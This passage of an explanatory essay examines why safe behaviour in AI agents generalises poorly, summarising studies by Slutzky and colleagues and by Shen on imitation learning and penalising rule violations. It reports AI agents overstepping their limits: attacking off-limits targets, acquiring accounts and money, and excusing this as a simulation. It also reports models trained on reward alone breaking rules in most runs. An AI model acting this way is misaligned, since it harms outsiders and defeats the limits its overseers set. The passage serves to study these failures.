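Wijk and colleagues had six days to review a very large amount of material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search it. They warn that Sol, which had taken part in the attack, may have given too charitable an account of the agents' reasoning. Such an error would make the agents look better than they were, so it casts little doubt on the finding that the agents knew they were out of bounds.

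### Acting under doubt

An agent may also be unsure whether its target is real. How much doubt should stop it depends on how bad each mistake would be, as with the water company's disconnections. If there is a 5% chance that the target is real and off limits, the agent should stop if harming a stranger is more than 19 times as bad as needlessly failing one exercise, and most people would put the ratio far higher.

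Mythos 5 therefore had good reason to stop even if it sincerely thought it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic similarly says that the model fell short of ideal behaviour by going to such lengths, whatever it believed. While trying to publish the package, it had needed an email account, then a phone number for that account, and had tried to get money to pay for the number. Each step was another chance to notice that its environment was unusually complete for a simulation.

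An agent's recorded reasoning is not conclusive evidence of what it believed. The model produces this text before acting, but the action doesn't always match it, as with the maths models that calculated the right answer and then chose option A. An admission such as "arguably unauthorized" is fairly strong evidence that the model had recognized the problem, because it is hard to see why it would write that otherwise. A statement that everything is simulated is weaker evidence that the model believed this, because the statement also justifies finishing the task.

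### Imitating a safe teacher

None of these incidents was a controlled experiment, so they can't show whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks less well than skill does. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) tested this by training some agents to imitate a teacher that does its tasks safely and others to imitate a teacher that ignores safety. They then compared how closely each agent matched its teacher on tasks it had not practised.

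They argue that part of the difficulty comes from safety itself and would remain with better training methods. For example, if a drone's destination moves a metre to the left, the direct route shifts by about as much. But if there is a forbidden area in the way, the same move may switch the best route from one side of the area to the other. An agent that has practised flying to nearby points can easily guess the new direct route, but it may well get the safe one wrong.

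The *Lipschitz constant* measures how sharply the right behaviour can change as the task changes. Let $Q$ describe a task and let $K(Q)$ be the best *controller* for it, the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Then

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\neq Q_2}\frac{\lVert K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1-Q_2\rVert},$$

which is the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. Suppose an agent faces a new task at a distance of 0.1 from one it has mastered, and simply reuses the old controller. If the constant is 2, the controller is off by at most 0.2. If the constant is 40, it could be off by as much as 4.

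Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for a simple kind of system in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the agent's action and an outside disturbance. The task sets the penalty for each departure from the desired state. An ordinary controller does best on average, while a safe one does as well as possible against the worst disturbance of a limited total size. Under certain technical conditions, the Lipschitz constant for safe control is at least a certain multiple of the constant for ordinary control, and that multiple can be arbitrarily large.

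The factor can also be smaller than 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that safe control is harder. In a one-dimensional system with the other quantities in the formula set to 1, the factor is about 1.7 if a tenth of any deviation persists to the next step, but about 0.67 if a quarter persists. The guarantee is therefore strongest for systems that settle quickly on their own, where an ordinary controller has little to do and hardly varies with the task. In simulations, the constant for safe control was consistently larger, even where the proof did not apply.

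A high constant allows large errors but does not guarantee them, since an agent might still do well if the right behaviour changes sharply in only a few places. Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier research to link the constant to difficulty in learning, and on experiments to show that the difficulty occurs in practice.

In one experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated four-rotor drone to different positions. One safe teacher avoided forbidden regions, and another coped with the worst forces that might push the drone off course. In the other, Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters, imitated how GPT-5.2 created and handled customer records. The safe version of GPT-5.2 would, for example, notify the user before saving personal information or warn about an invalid email address. The errors in the table measure how far an agent's actions were from its teacher's, so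 they can be compared within each experiment but not between the two.

| Experiment and teacher | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, ignoring safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter, avoiding forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, coping with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records, ignoring safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records, safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |

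On practised tasks, the differences between safe and unsafe teachers were within the variation between repeated trials. On new tasks, the quadcopter's error was six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with an unsafe one. But none of the quadcopter agents transferred well, since error grew about 75-fold even with the unsafe teacher. The customer-records result is clearer, because error rose by only 7% with the unsafe teacher, compared with 57% with the safe one. This suggests that the language model had learned the work in a way that transferred to new tasks, but not the precautions.

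These errors do not measure accidents. An agent that words a sensible warning differently from its teacher may score worse without putting anyone at risk. The agents were also very small by 2026 standards.

### Penalising violations during training

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, reports more success at getting safe behaviour to carry over. The study used reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. Each training task states a rule and can be completed without breaking it, but an agent that breaks the rule can earn more reward than any agent that obeys. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs and is allowed a fixed number of requests to an outside service. Nothing prevents it from exceeding that number, and the extra requests help it get more work done.

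The reward therefore measures useful work accurately, much as the coin was the correct reward in CoinRun, but it does not account for the rule. Shen trained one version of the model on this reward alone and another with a one-point penalty whenever the record of a run contained a violation. The table shows the results on the computing task. The first three rows cover the limited allowance, and the last covers the same jobs with wider permission.

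| | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Runs that met the goal without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, limited allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, wider permission | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The last row shows that the model had learned to adjust its behaviour to the permission it was given, so the penalty had not simply taught it to make few requests. In one pair of runs, it made 9 requests under the limited allowance and 17 when it had permission for more, without breaking either rule.

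Training on work alone led to violations even when most of the tasks contained no temptation. After a longer training run in which a quarter of the tasks were tempting, the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of its runs on the computing task. Adding the penalty afterwards only partly reduced the violations, so including it from the start seems better.

In principle, the penalty works only if it is larger than the extra reward from breaking the rule. If a violation earns 0.3 more than the best honest run, a penalty of 1 is enough when every violation is detected. If a checker catches only a fifth of violations, the expected penalty falls to 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 gained by cheating. Shen built the tasks so that software could check every action, which is possible in few real workplaces.

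### New wordings, new permissions and different work

The penalty's effect carried over to 24 new computing tasks with different allowances and differently worded rules. It also carried over to a different kind of permission. In training, one allowance covered everything, but in this test each account had its own, which other accounts could not use. The penalty-trained model committed fewer profitable violations than both the untrained model and the model trained on work alone.

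Shen then tested a model on allocating limited resources after training it only on repairing software and publishing valid evidence of the repair. On new allocation tasks, it committed profitable violations in 27.4% of runs, compared with 45.2% for a model trained on the same repairs without the penalty.

Models trained with a penalty for breaking resource limits did better in workflows where the rules about evidence changed partway through. For instance, a product's owner might revise a safety check after the product had passed it, so the agent needed a new report before release. The penalty-trained model finished 89.1% of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on work alone. When the owner also withdrew and later restored permission to use an outside supplier, the advantage shrank to 10.9 percentage points. In a third workflow, an approval message introduced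 new requirements. The penalty raised safe completion from 27.1% to 62.5%, but the model still failed to finish safely in more than a third of runs, apparently often just after being told it could proceed.

These comparisons are with a model that was rewarded for breaking rules during training. The penalty may therefore account for part of each gap by keeping training from making the model less safe, rather than by making it safer than the original model.

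### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Slutzky and colleagues asked whether safe behaviour carries over as well as skill, while Shen mainly asked whether it carries over at all. On the workflows with changing evidence, both of Shen's trained models did all the required work, but the safer one completed only 89.1% of the tasks safely. Skill also carried over better than safety in the workflow with the approval message, where the penalty-trained model did 99.8% of the work and was safe in 62.5% of runs.

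The agents also had different information. Shen's tasks always stated the applicable rule, in both training and testing, so the model could learn a general habit of reading and following rules. In the customer-records experiment, GPT-5.2 had the safety requirements in its prompt, but Llama 3.2 saw only the task, the web pages and the earlier commands, so it had to infer the precautions from what its teacher did. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety requirements that make the relationship between them simpler. Stating the rule in words may be a rough way to do that.

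The training methods also differed. Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation and acknowledge that learning from interaction might work differently. Shen's model tried actions and lost points for violations, which gave it direct evidence of which ones were prohibited. Repeating the customer-records experiment with the safety requirements in the student's prompt would help show whether the stated rule or the training method matters more.

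Each result is also limited in scope. The proof covers only linear systems and one kind of safety, and the experiments used small agents. Shen tested one small model on constructed tasks with explicit rules and complete records, and says it is untested whether the effect of training on work alone grows with model size.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents had a stated limit and many recognised that they were crossing it, so penalising violations during training is a plausible remedy. That penalty would have helped less in Anthropic's tests, where the prompt named no targets as off limits and was wrong about internet access. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed the permitted systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Mythos 5 went on attacking after researchers had made its situation clearer, so a better prompt may not be enough for that model.
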